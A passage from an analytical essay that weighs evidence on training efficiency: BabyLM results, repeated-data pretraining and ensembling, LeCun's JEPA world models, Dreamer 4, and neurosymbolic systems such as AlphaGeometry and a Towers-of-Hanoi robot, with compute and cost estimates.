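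The 2025 round also limited the total number of words a model could train on, counting repeats, to 100 million for Strict-Small models and a billion for Strict models, which is ten passes through the text in each case. The organizers had noticed in 2024 that more passes gave better scores, which favoured teams with more hardware. They also thought it implausible that children hear anything dozens or hundreds of times. *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026), the call for the next round, keeps the ten-pass limit.

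The small models did very well on grammar. Some entries scored about as high as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one paired with it. They did much worse on EWoK, which tests basic knowledge of the physical and social world in a similar way. Most scores were between 50 and 56 per cent, and guessing would get 50. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, they scored below both people and the large Llama model. A hundred million words seem to be enough to learn most English grammar, but far too few, with current methods, to learn how the world works. This partly supports the objection about facts, although EWoK tests things that children know.

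The small models also couldn't pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability that makes LLMs useful. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test their entrants this way but gave up. They cite earlier work which found that the internal circuits behind this ability form only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. LLMs are in this sense quite data-efficient once trained, but it takes trillions of tokens of training to make them so.

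The BabyLM organizers' findings about compute changed between 2024 and 2025. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported a strong correlation between training FLOP and performance. In 2025, when the challenge limited passes over the training data, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship in either text track, and a positive one only in the track where models received feedback from a larger model. They conclude that better methods can help in ways other than letting teams use more compute.

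The 2025 result is weaker evidence than it looks. The limit removed the easiest way to spend more compute, which made any correlation harder to detect. Teams also reported their own FLOP, and some of the reports appear to be mistakes. The organizers' chart for Strict-Small includes values as low as about 1e5 FLOP, but their own 31-million-parameter baseline for that track would take about 3e16. New methods also made little progress that year. On the Strict track's language tasks, the winner scored 58.4, while the organizers' retrained version of the 2024 winner scored 63.0. On Strict-Small, the winner beat the best of these baselines by one point, 58.3 to 57.3.

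### Saving data by spending compute

A second group of experiments keeps the text fixed and increases compute for as long as it helps. The results matter to developers because compute seems to be growing much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3 per cent a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. At those rates, developers would have about 1,000 times as much compute in five years, but only 16 per cent more text.

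The obvious way to spend the extra compute is to train on the same text repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, and that the gains fade quickly after that. Eventually the network "overfits", meaning it learns quirks of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

Kim and colleagues looked for ways to delay overfitting when training on 200 million tokens of web text. Under the standard method, networks overfit if they had too many parameters or made too many passes over the data, so a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased the weight decay, a setting that discourages memorizing by shrinking every parameter slightly at each training step. The best value for their largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. With that change, larger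 networks again did better than smaller ones, up to the largest they trained, which had seven parameters for every token.

Next they trained several networks separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. Networks that start from different random numbers learn different patterns, so the average makes fewer errors than any one of them. An ensemble of five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each predicted new text as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much data. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many networks of infinite size.

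Kim and colleagues' rule for ensembles would give each network 16 passes over the data, and training five such networks would take about 1.3e20 FLOP. The same compute could train one network of about a billion parameters on 21 billion fresh tokens, at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That is 100 times the text Kim and colleagues limited themselves to, and the resulting model would almost certainly be better than the ensemble.

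The ensemble would also take more compute to run, because every network has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this by having eight networks of 300 million parameters generate text, then training a single new network of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The single network kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage and takes an eighth as much compute to run, though training it adds to the compute used to train the eight.

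One of their results could come close to saving compute. They trained an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on mathematics, using 4 billion tokens from a collection of 73 billion. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 for a model trained on all 73 billion. Whether the ensemble saves compute depends on how many passes each model made through the 4 billion tokens. At a little over two passes each, the eight models would use as much compute as one model's single pass through the full collection. Part of the gain came from using smaller batches, which alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5. The 73-billion-token model kept its original settings and might have improved with the same change.

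### Slowrun

In 2026 the research company Q Labs took this further with Slowrun, an open benchmark that fixes the training data at 100 million tokens of web text and allows almost unlimited compute. The name is a play on the NanoGPT "speedruns", in which people compete to train a small model as fast as possible. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained 1.8-billion-parameter networks on the Slowrun text.

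Their method gets many models out of a few training runs. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, rises and falls in cycles of two passes through the training data. At the end of each cycle, when the network has settled into a good state, the researchers save a copy. The next rise in the learning rate pushes the network towards a different state. Each new copy also learns partly from the previous copy's predictions. Two runs of 128 passes each yield 128 copies, and a final step calculates how much weight to give each copy when combining their predictions.

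With 256 passes in total, the copies together matched what Slowrun's reference method would achieve with about 12 times as much data. The increase in compute was again much larger than the saving in data. Mandal and colleagues' networks processed 25.6 billion tokens, 21 times as many as a network of the same size would process in one pass through 1.2 billion fresh tokens. The difference in compute is larger still, because each token went through ten of the network's 30 layers five times, which roughly doubles the arithmetic per token.

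| Passes over 100 million tokens | Data saving | Tokens processed, compared with one pass over the equivalent fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 256, ordinary ensemble | about 10-fold | 26 times as many |
| 256, Mandal and colleagues' method | about 12-fold | 21 times as many |
| 960, Mandal and colleagues' method | about 12.9-fold | 74 times as many |

The last row shows returns diminishing quickly, since nearly four times the compute added less than one further multiple of data. But the amount of compute needed for a given saving in data isn't fixed. Mandal and colleagues matched the ordinary ensemble's result with 56 passes instead of 256, which is a gain in compute efficiency for a developer already committed to 100 million tokens.

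### Whether the gains survive at scale

The largest network that these researchers trained from scratch has less than 1/200 as many parameters as Llama 3.1-405B. The researchers disagree about what would happen with larger networks. Kim and colleagues repeated their work with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the saving stays about the same at every scale, though they describe the fits as noisy.

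Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, expect the gains to shrink. They trained networks of 14 to 600 million parameters and estimated what each repeated token is worth compared with a fresh one. The relevant part of their formula is:

effective data = D + η × D'

Here D is the number of fresh tokens, D' is the number of repeated tokens, and η is the value of a repeated token relative to a fresh one, from 0 to 1. As D' grows, η falls, and ηD' levels off. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted constants imply that endless repetition helps at most as much as adding fresh text about four times the size of the original for a network of 600 million parameters, and about twice the size for one of 3 billion. Having another model paraphrase the text works better than repetition for very small networks, but their extrapolation suggests that it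 doesn't help above 7 billion parameters.

The limit that Qin and colleagues found may be partly due to their batch size, the amount of text a network processes before each adjustment of its parameters. They used batches of 512 text sequences throughout. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, varied the batch size while training a network of 1.5 billion parameters on a billion tokens. With batches of 512, the network stopped improving after 8 passes through the data, but with batches of 64 it kept improving for 20. Min thinks the noise in small batches works against memorizing. Cutting the documents into new sequences for each pass, along with changing how the network stores its vocabulary, extended the improvement to 32 passes. A smaller network, with 153 million parameters, kept improving for 240 passes.

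Small batches limit how many chips can work on a step at once, and the steps have to happen one after another, so training can be slow even when the total compute is within reach. Min extrapolates that a network of 70 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion different tokens, might need more than 20 years to learn nearly everything it can from its text. One pass would take 4.2e24 FLOP, so even 20 passes would use less than a fifth of the compute xAI used for Grok 4.

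All of these methods keep ordinary gradient descent and get more from each token by processing it more often. Children don't seem to learn this way. So the experiments are little evidence against the possibility of a method that learns as much from hearing something once as a child does, but they don't demonstrate one either.

### Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation

The two start-ups are looking for something closer to such a method. The Decoder reports that Flapping Airplanes is considering new loss functions (the measures of error that training tries to reduce) and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent. If it replaced gradient descent, the formula C = 6ND might no longer apply, because four of the formula's six operations come from the backward pass that gradient descent needs. A different learning rule could take more or fewer operations per token.

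Core Automation wants its models to learn continuously from experience and to need 100 times less data. The company was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion when The Decoder reported this. The data reduction it wants is about eight times the saving that Mandal and colleagues measured, but the company didn't specify its baseline in that report.

The Decoder reports one estimate about people and one target for future models, but no experimental results from either company. Sequoia Capital's account of Flapping Airplanes has no measurements either. In it, Sequoia praises the founders and argues that AI needs two or three research breakthroughs, from projects that may take five to ten years. Sequoia owns part of the company and gains if others believe this. It may still be right that data has become the bottleneck, since Kim and colleagues start from the same premise. But removing that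 bottleneck would help developers use their growing stock of compute, so they might well buy more chips.

### When fewer examples would mean less compute

Whether it is worth using more compute to learn from less data depends on what the data costs. Grok 4's training cost about a dollar per 1e18 FLOP. At that price, one pass through a million tokens costs about $2.40 for a network of Llama's size. If a specialist is paid $50 an hour and writes 1,000 words in that time, a million tokens of their writing would cost $37,500.

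Suppose Mandal and colleagues' result held for a network this large, which nobody has shown, so that 256 passes over a million tokens worked as well as one pass over 12 million. The 256 passes would cost about $600, but the developer would avoid paying over $400,000 to commission another 11 million tokens. If the text were free on the web, the developer would pay $600 instead of $29 for the single pass. Both cases would use 21 times more compute.

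Robotics looks more like the first case. An hour of a robot's experience takes an hour to collect, wears the machine and may need a person to supervise it, so a developer would be willing to go over each recording hundreds of times. Data on rare diseases or unusual accidents is even scarcer, because developers can't produce more of it on demand, whatever their budget.

A method has to learn more from each pass to reduce training compute as well. This would matter most for learning on the job, where nobody could collect a trillion tokens about how one office works. Suppose a model of Llama's size received 10,000 tokens of corrections from its user every day. Learning them in one pass would take an H100 about 45 seconds, and learning them in 100 passes would take over an hour. If a million users each had a separate copy of the model to update, the 100-pass method would use as much compute as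 Llama's training every 16 days, while the one-pass method would take more than four years to use that much.

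## World models that predict in abstract form

LeCun wants to change what networks predict. LLMs predict the next word and video generators predict pixels, and he thinks both waste capacity on details that are unpredictable and unnecessary. A network that ignored these details might need less data or compute to learn, but LeCun mainly argues that it could do things LLMs never will.

### Blades of grass

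In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) begins by asking how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals. He proposes a world model that predicts a description of what will happen next instead of the raw image. In *V-JEPA 2*, which LeCun co-wrote at Meta, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) illustrate the reason with the example of a field of grass. It is useful to predict the path of an object moving across the field, but a model that predicts pixels also has to predict the position of every blade of grass.

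Suppose a rolling ball covers 1 per cent of the pixels in such a video. If training reduces the average error over all pixels, the ball counts for only 1 per cent of the score. Purely random detail may do limited harm, because the network soon learns to guess the average, which is the best it can do. More training is probably wasted on detail that is hard but possible to predict, such as how light falls on the grass, because the network keeps improving at it even though this doesn't help with catching the ball.

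The argument is weaker for text. An LLM can assign a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 possible next tokens, while the possible next frames of a video are too numerous to list. Writers also leave out most irrelevant detail, such as the position of each blade of grass. Exact wording is still often arbitrary, so LeCun's objection partly applies to LLMs too, but a reduction in compute measured on video is a poor guide to the reduction possible on text.

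### How a JEPA learns

LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding, or representation, is the list of numbers a network uses to describe an input. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced I-JEPA, the version for still images.

I-JEPA cuts a picture into small patches and picks four rectangular blocks, each covering 15 to 20 per cent of the picture. It hides these blocks and passes most of what remains to a network called the context encoder, which produces a representation of each visible patch. A second network, the target encoder, does the same for the whole picture, hidden blocks included. A third and smaller network, the predictor, receives the context encoder's output and the position of a hidden block, and predicts what the target encoder produced there. The loss for one patch is:

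loss = |p - t|²

Here p is the predicted representation and t is the one the target encoder produces. Training adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to reduce the average loss. The system doesn't have to generate the hidden pixels, so the encoders can leave out the grass.

This loss can reach zero without the encoders learning anything useful. If both encoders turn every picture into a row of zeros, the predictor only has to output zeros to be exactly right. Researchers call this collapse. It can also be partial, when the representations differ from each other in only a few directions. For example, a representation of 192 numbers might just repeat one number 192 times. Methods that reconstruct pixels don't have this problem, because a row of zeros contains no information about the picture to be reconstructed.

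I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, the video version, avoid collapse by directly training only one of their two encoders, the context encoder. The target encoder's parameters are a moving average of the context encoder's, so they change more slowly. This works, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that the procedure doesn't in general minimize any well-defined quantity and is poorly understood in theory. Other teams try to prevent collapse by pushing the representations of different pictures apart or by starting with a pretrained encoder.

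Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replace these tricks with a second term in the loss:

total loss = prediction error + λ × departure from a bell curve

The number λ sets the weight of the second term. To compute that term, the program projects the representations of a batch of inputs onto many random directions, which gives one list of numbers per direction. A statistical test then measures how far each list is from a bell curve of fixed width. Collapsed representations give a single spike in every direction, so they fail the test badly. If every direction shows the right bell curve, then by a theorem the whole cloud of representations has the intended shape, which is equally wide in all directions. Balestriero and LeCun prove that this shape minimizes the expected error on later tasks that aren't known in advance.

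LeJEPA mostly improves reliability. With a large network of the same design, it scores 79 per cent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, while I-JEPA scored 79.3 per cent two years earlier. But LeJEPA is also easier to tune, which saves compute. Maes and colleagues' system, which uses the same method, has one setting to tune, while PLDM, the closest earlier system, has six. Trying every combination of ten values per setting would take ten training runs for the first system and a million for PLDM. Nobody would try all million, but compute figures for a single run leave out any search that came before it.

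A representation that hasn't collapsed may still describe the wrong things. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero, proves that under certain conditions LeJEPA recovers the true state of the world behind the images, such as an object's position and speed. One condition is that the training data cover the possible states evenly. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports that the three tested this on images of a simulated two-jointed arm. When the arm's positions covered the whole range evenly, the representation accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the joint angles. When the arm was pursuing a goal, as people and robots are in most recordings of them at work, the figure never exceeded 50 per cent.

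### Planning with predictions

To plan, a system also has to predict the effects of its actions. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder on video alone. They then froze it and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The predictor uses a movement of the arm and the representation of the current frame to predict the representation of the next frame. They named the result V-JEPA 2-AC.

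The user gives the robot a photograph of the goal, for example a cup standing in a new place. The system encodes the photograph and the current camera image, samples 800 random movements and predicts the outcome of each. It scores each outcome by the distance between its representation and the goal's. Then it samples another 800 movements close to the best ones, and so on for ten rounds. The arm makes the best-scoring movement, the camera takes a new picture and the planning starts again. To plan further ahead, the system samples sequences of movements and feeds each prediction back into the predictor, but the arm still makes only the first movement before the system plans again.

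Planning like this moves much of the computation from training to use. The predictor has 300 million parameters and describes a frame with 256 patches, so 8,000 predictions take about 1.2e15 FLOP. Planning one movement of at most 13 centimetres therefore takes as much compute as generating 1,500 tokens with Llama 3.1-405B. The compute needed grows quickly as the system plans further ahead. If the arm had ten possible movements at each step, there would be 100,000 five-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. Errors also build up as the system makes predictions from its own predictions. For these reasons, Assran and colleagues helped the robot with longer tasks. When it had to pick up a cup and put it elsewhere, they gave it three photographs, showing the cup in the gripper, near its destination and in place.

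In *LeMario* (2026), the developer Benjamin Bai describes a similar limit after rebuilding Maes and colleagues' system for the video game Super Mario Bros. His model predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines and could steer Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby goal, but it couldn't reliably get him over the first large obstacle on the way to a distant one. This is one person's hobby project, but the problem is general. Two scenes can have similar representations and still be many moves apart.

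### Savings, and the baselines behind them

I-JEPA is the clearest case of a saving in training compute. Its developers trained a large version in under 72 hours on 16 A100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. They claimed it was more than ten times as efficient as a masked autoencoder, which fills in the hidden patches pixel by pixel. They attribute this to needing about a fifth as many training steps, each taking 7 per cent longer, but that gives a saving of a little under fivefold. I-JEPA also finished with higher accuracy, 79.3 per cent against 77.2, so it would have matched the masked autoencoder before its training ended, which may explain the rest of the claimed saving. The masked autoencoder was better at counting objects, for which small details probably matter.

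The same developers tested LeCun's argument more directly by training their system to predict pixels instead of representations. With labels for 1 per cent of ImageNet, the pixel version was 40.7 per cent accurate, compared with 66.9 per cent for the original. This exaggerates the disadvantage of predicting pixels, because a masked autoencoder of the same size, designed to predict pixels, scored 67.1 per cent on the same test after longer training.

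The saving in compute looks modest with smaller networks. Timings in *PhiJEPA* (2026) imply that a full I-JEPA run takes about 56 hours, while a masked autoencoder on its usual, longer schedule takes 80, a factor of 1.4. The timings come from different hardware, and neither comparison holds accuracy fixed, so the saving may not actually rise from 1.4 to 5 with the size of the network. If it does, it might be a scale-dependent improvement, the kind that would matter most for AGI.

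To settle this, someone would have to train both kinds of model on the same data with several compute budgets and fit a scaling law to each. No one seems to have published such a comparison for world models. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* comes closest, with a chart of accuracy on the 1 per cent test against GPU-hours that shows I-JEPA ahead of the older methods. The chart covers one task and a few image models from 2023. Assran and colleagues show that V-JEPA 2 improves with more data, parameters and training steps, but they did not train a pixel-predicting counterpart, and they warn that the rival encoders in their tables were trained on different data.

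V-JEPA 2-AC's main reported saving is in planning time. On one RTX 4090, it took 16 seconds to choose a movement, while Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, took four minutes. V-JEPA 2-AC also evaluated ten times as many possible movements in those 16 seconds, so each prediction was about 150 times faster. It picked up a cup and placed it elsewhere in eight of ten attempts, while Cosmos failed in all ten.

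Part of this advantage comes from size, since Cosmos has 7 billion parameters and V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor has 300 million. No one had previously reported using Cosmos to control a robot, either. V-JEPA 2-AC's abstract description of a frame takes about 360,000 numbers, more than the roughly 197,000 in the frame's pixels. The system saves compute because it doesn't have to turn its predictions back into a convincing picture.

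How much data this approach saves depends on which data one counts. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2-AC on 23,000 robot recordings, while Octo, a model that learns to imitate demonstrations, had trained on over a million. V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed a cup in 80 per cent of attempts, compared with 15 per cent for Octo. But V-JEPA 2-AC was built on V-JEPA 2, which had already trained on more than a million hours of internet video, over 60 times the number of hours LeCun estimates a four-year-old has been awake.

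In 2026, Maes and colleagues introduced LeWorldModel, a small model with 15 million parameters that learns directly from pixels and trains on a single graphics card in a few hours. It describes each frame with 192 numbers and plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. DINO-WM, which uses an encoder pretrained on about 124 million images, is also a JEPA, so the speedup reflects the benefit of a smaller description rather than of not predicting pixels. *UniJEPA* (2026) does compare against generative world models, and reports planning up to tens of times faster.

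LeWorldModel beat DINO-WM at pushing a block into position and moving a two-jointed arm, but it was slightly worse at handling a cube and lost in the simplest test, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that the bell-curve term works badly when there is so little to describe. In their tests, the model's predictions captured the overall scene but lost some finer details, including useful ones such as the angle of the robot's hand.

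### Minecraft from recordings

The largest data saving comes from a system that does predict pixels. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system that learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recordings, without playing during training. Obtaining a diamond takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. According to the paper, Dreamer 4 clearly outperformed VPT, OpenAI's earlier agent trained on recordings, with 100 times less data.

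Dreamer 4 learns in three phases. In the first, one network learns to compress video frames and another learns to predict the compressed frames that follow each action. In the second, the agent learns to imitate the recorded players and to predict rewards. In the third, the agent practises inside the world model, which generates the consequences of its actions, and learns from the predicted rewards. It does the computation for planning during training, so when it plays, it acts at once instead of searching through plans. Assran and colleagues suggest training a policy in a similar way to speed up their robot.

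Dreamer 4's compressing network trains by reconstructing hidden patches of the image in pixels, as a masked autoencoder does. LeCun's objection to reconstructing pixels therefore applies to Dreamer 4, yet no JEPA result cited here matches its saving in data. Its result is evidence for world models in general, but not for leaving out the pixels. LeCun's defenders could answer that Minecraft is made of large, uniform blocks and so has little unpredictable fine detail, such as blades of grass.

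Dreamer 4's predecessor learned without human recordings but needed a great deal of practice. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, about two months of continuous play at 20 actions per second. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find one. Larger versions of the agent learned from less data, another case of using more compute to save data.

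### From robot arms to AGI

The table below shows these results alongside the estimated compute used for each. The estimates for I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 are based on the A100s running at an assumed 40 per cent of their top speed, and the estimate for LeWorldModel is based on an assumed five hours on an H100.

| System | What it saved | Compared with | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | Training compute, about 5-fold (over 10-fold claimed) | A masked autoencoder | 5e20 |
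| V-JEPA 2-AC | Planning time, 15-fold | Cosmos, a video generator | 3e22 |
| LeWorldModel | Planning time, up to 48-fold | DINO-WM, another JEPA | at most 1e19 |
| Dreamer 4 | Data, 100-fold | OpenAI's VPT | unknown; 256 to 1,024 chips |

All four used far less compute than Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, but they only recognize images, move objects around a table or play one game. V-JEPA 2 used slightly more compute than the 2e22 FLOP that Byrnes expects to be enough for an entire AGI, yet it can't move a cup without photographs of the intermediate steps. It would have needed about eight times more compute if Assran and colleagues hadn't trained it mostly on short, low-resolution clips, and that reduction has nothing to do with abstract prediction.

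These systems also don't replace LLMs for tasks that involve language. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM so that it could answer questions about videos, and their best results came at a scale of 8 billion parameters. Training an LLM of that size on as much text as Llama 3.1-405B was trained on would take 7.5e23 FLOP, over 25 times the compute used for V-JEPA 2. Someone who expects world models to make AGI possible with little compute has to explain how the system would acquire knowledge of law or chemistry, and how much compute that would take.

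LeCun doesn't claim to have shown this. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he argued that LLMs are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but won't lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He said much the same about their growing skill at programming in remarks to Wired, repeated in The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. His claim is about what LLMs can become, and it could be true even if a capable world model needed more compute than any LLM.

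AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta in November 2025, has raised $1.03 billion. ABC Money's *AI World Models Funding Explodes To $1B For LeCun Startup* (2026) lists computing and talent as its two main costs. The money would pay for two training runs like Grok 4's or, at the same price per chip-hour, about 8,000 like V-JEPA 2's. This budget suggests that AMI Labs expects to need much more than a few graphics cards, but it doesn't prove that the finished method will be expensive, because research takes many failed experiments.

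LeCun's colleagues reply that JEPA's structure gives it an advantage over generative world models. Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, on AMI Labs' research chief Pascale Fung at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, calls this a natural structural advantage. If so, it should persist as the models grow, and a larger JEPA could show that it does. AMI Labs seems not to have released a larger JEPA by early October 2026. When the company raised the money, its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that the project would start with fundamental research and wouldn't have a product within three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The JEPA work published in 2026 comes largely from LeCun and his university collaborators. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a September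 TechCrunch article, gives AMI Labs as its leading example of secrecy.

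## Neurosymbolic hybrids and program search

A robot that plans with a learned world model can't look far ahead, because each prediction is slightly wrong and the errors build up. A chess program uses exact rules, so it can look 20 moves ahead and still have every piece on the right square. Supporters of neurosymbolic systems want this advantage in many more fields. They would combine a neural network, which handles perception and guesswork, with explicit rules, programs or logical search.

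### How explicit rules save work

Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, uses sorting as an example. A network can learn to sort lists of five numbers from a massive number of examples, though it still makes occasional mistakes, and it has to be retrained on more data to sort lists of ten. A few lines of ordinary code sort a list of any length correctly. If a computer could find those lines from a handful of examples, it would need almost no training data, and the program would take almost no compute to run.

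One way to find a program that solves a task is to try combinations of operations until one turns every example input into the right output. If there are 20 possible operations at each step and the task needs a 10-step program, there are 20^10 candidates, or about 10 trillion. A computer that tested a million per second would need about four months to try them all. If a neural network could use the examples to narrow each step to three likely operations, 3^10 (about 59,000) candidates would be left, and the same computer could test them in 0.06 seconds.

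The network's own compute also counts. The network would make a choice at each of about 30,000 branching points. At one token per choice, a network of 151 million parameters would use 9e12 FLOP, which an RTX 4090 could perform in about a tenth of a second. Llama 3.1-405B would use 2.4e16 FLOP, which is more than the unguided search needs if testing a candidate takes 1,000 operations. Guidance therefore saves compute only if the network is small or the program is long.

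Guidance also doesn't stop the number of candidates from growing exponentially with program length. If the network narrows the choices at each step from 20 to three, a 27-step program has nearly as many candidates as a 10-step program had before. The same amount of search can therefore cover programs 2.7 times longer, which is useful, but these are still far shorter than an operating system. The network also has to include the right operation among its three at every step. If it does so 95 per cent of the time, it will miss 40 per cent of 10-step programs.

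A checker that discards wrong answers can save compute even without rules for finding right ones. Suppose a small model uses a thousandth as much compute per answer as a large one, but only one in 100 of its answers is right. With a reliable checker that uses little compute, the small model needs 100 attempts on average to get a right answer, which takes a tenth of the compute of a single answer from the large model. Without the checker, the 100 attempts are nearly useless because nobody can tell which one is right.

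### AlphaGeometry

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that combines guided search with a checker. AlphaGeometry proves plane geometry theorems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students.

A person first translates the problem into a formal language of points, lines and circles. A symbolic engine then applies fixed rules of geometry, and solves equations between angles and lengths, until no new facts follow. If the theorem isn't among these facts, a language model proposes an extra point and the engine runs again. For example, if the engine can't prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, the language model proposes the midpoint of the third side. This splits the triangle into two halves with matching sides, which lets the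 engine complete the proof. On harder problems the loop can repeat up to 16 times, and the system keeps the 512 most promising sets of extra points at each round. A bad suggestion wastes one run of the engine but can't make a proof wrong, provided the engine is correct.

The engine also produced the training data. It deduced what it could from nearly a billion random diagrams, which gave 100 million different theorems with proofs, 9 million of them using extra points. The compute divides roughly as follows:

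| Part of AlphaGeometry | Hardware | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Generating theorems | 100,000 CPU workers for 72 hours | 7.2 million worker-hours |
| Training the network (151 million parameters) | 16 of Google's TPUv3 chips | about 5e21 FLOP |
| Solving a problem | Four GPU workers, plus a share of 10,000 CPU workers | about 375 CPU worker-hours |

The 5e21 FLOP figure is an estimate from the published training settings that assumes every training sequence was full. It is a hundred-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute but a quarter of what Byrnes expects an entire AGI to need, and the network trained with that compute only suggests points in geometry diagrams.

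The successor, AlphaGeometry2, kept the loop and enlarged nearly everything in it. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) replaced the small network with several based on Google's Gemini models and trained them on about 300 million theorems. They ran several searches in parallel, sharing proved facts between them, and made the engine over 300 times faster. The system solved 42 of the 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 27 for the original. The developers don't give the total compute. With one of the new networks, the system solved 27 problems after only 200 million tokens of training, while the original network's settings imply about 5 trillion tokens. The faster engine and better search probably account for much of that difference.

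### The same problems without a network

In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) removed the neural network. They wrote an engine about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, ran it on a 64-core machine without a graphics card, and added points at random. Then they replaced most of the random choices with a few rules of thumb, such as choosing a point where three or more lines or circles meet. The table shows the results on the 30 IMO problems that the original AlphaGeometry's language can express.

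| Method | Neural network | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | None | 14 |
| The same engine with earlier hand-written heuristics | None | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 151 million parameters | 25 (24 after Duan and colleagues found an error in one proof) |
| Duan and colleagues, random points | None | 25 |
| Duan and colleagues, rules of thumb | None | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Several, based on Gemini | 30 |

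On a larger and harder set of 409 problems, AlphaGeometry solved 177, adding random points solved 204 with a roughly comparable number of attempts, and using the rules of thumb solved 263. This comparison doesn't isolate what the network adds, because Duan and colleagues' engine can also handle two names for the same point, which AlphaGeometry's can't. But it suggests that a better engine could have replaced most of the training.

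Other geometry results agree. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) reports that an algebraic method from the 1970s did well on the same 30 problems with very little computation, and solved 27 of them when combined with AlphaGeometry. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) reports that its system solved all 30, and that a trained network played an important part in solving the two hardest. Duan and colleagues proved one of those two, problem 6 of 2008, without any network.

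This is about the strongest evidence possible for large savings in training compute, since training compute fell to zero. However, plane geometry is unusually well suited to the method. Mathematicians have written down its rules, and a computer can draw the figure and measure which facts are probably true before trying to prove them.

### A robot and the Towers of Hanoi

The best-known result of 2026 comes from robotics. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) at Tufts University compared a hybrid with π0, a neural network from Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Both controlled a simulated robot arm playing the Towers of Hanoi with blocks instead of the usual discs. The player moves a stack from one place to another, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

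The hybrid locates the blocks with a camera-based detector and gives their arrangement to a conventional planning program, which works out the moves. Small networks then carry out each move. The team trained the hybrid on 50 demonstrations of moving a single block and fine-tuned π0 on 300, half of them complete games with three blocks.

Training the hybrid on one RTX 4090 took 34 minutes and 0.85 megajoules of energy, while fine-tuning π0 on the same card took over 40 hours and 68.5 megajoules. That is 71 times the hours and 81 times the energy. The difference in FLOP is probably similar, but the team didn't measure it. The comparison leaves out π0's original training. Including it would widen the gap, but that training also gave π0 skills that the hybrid lacks. In use, the hybrid needed about a tenth as much energy as π0 per three-block game.

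π0's low success rate in the three-block game may be due to errors in carrying out moves rather than an inability to plan. Solving the game takes seven moves, so a robot that completes 87 per cent of single moves should finish about 0.87^7, or 38 per cent, of games, even with a perfect plan. The table applies this calculation to each system.

| System | Single moves completed | Three-block games won (expected from single moves) | Four-block games won (expected) |
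|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 99% | 95% (93%) | 78% (86%) |
| π0, told only to play the game | 87% | 34% (38%) | 0% (12%) |
| π0, told each correct move in turn | 60% | 0% (3%) | 0% (under 1%) |

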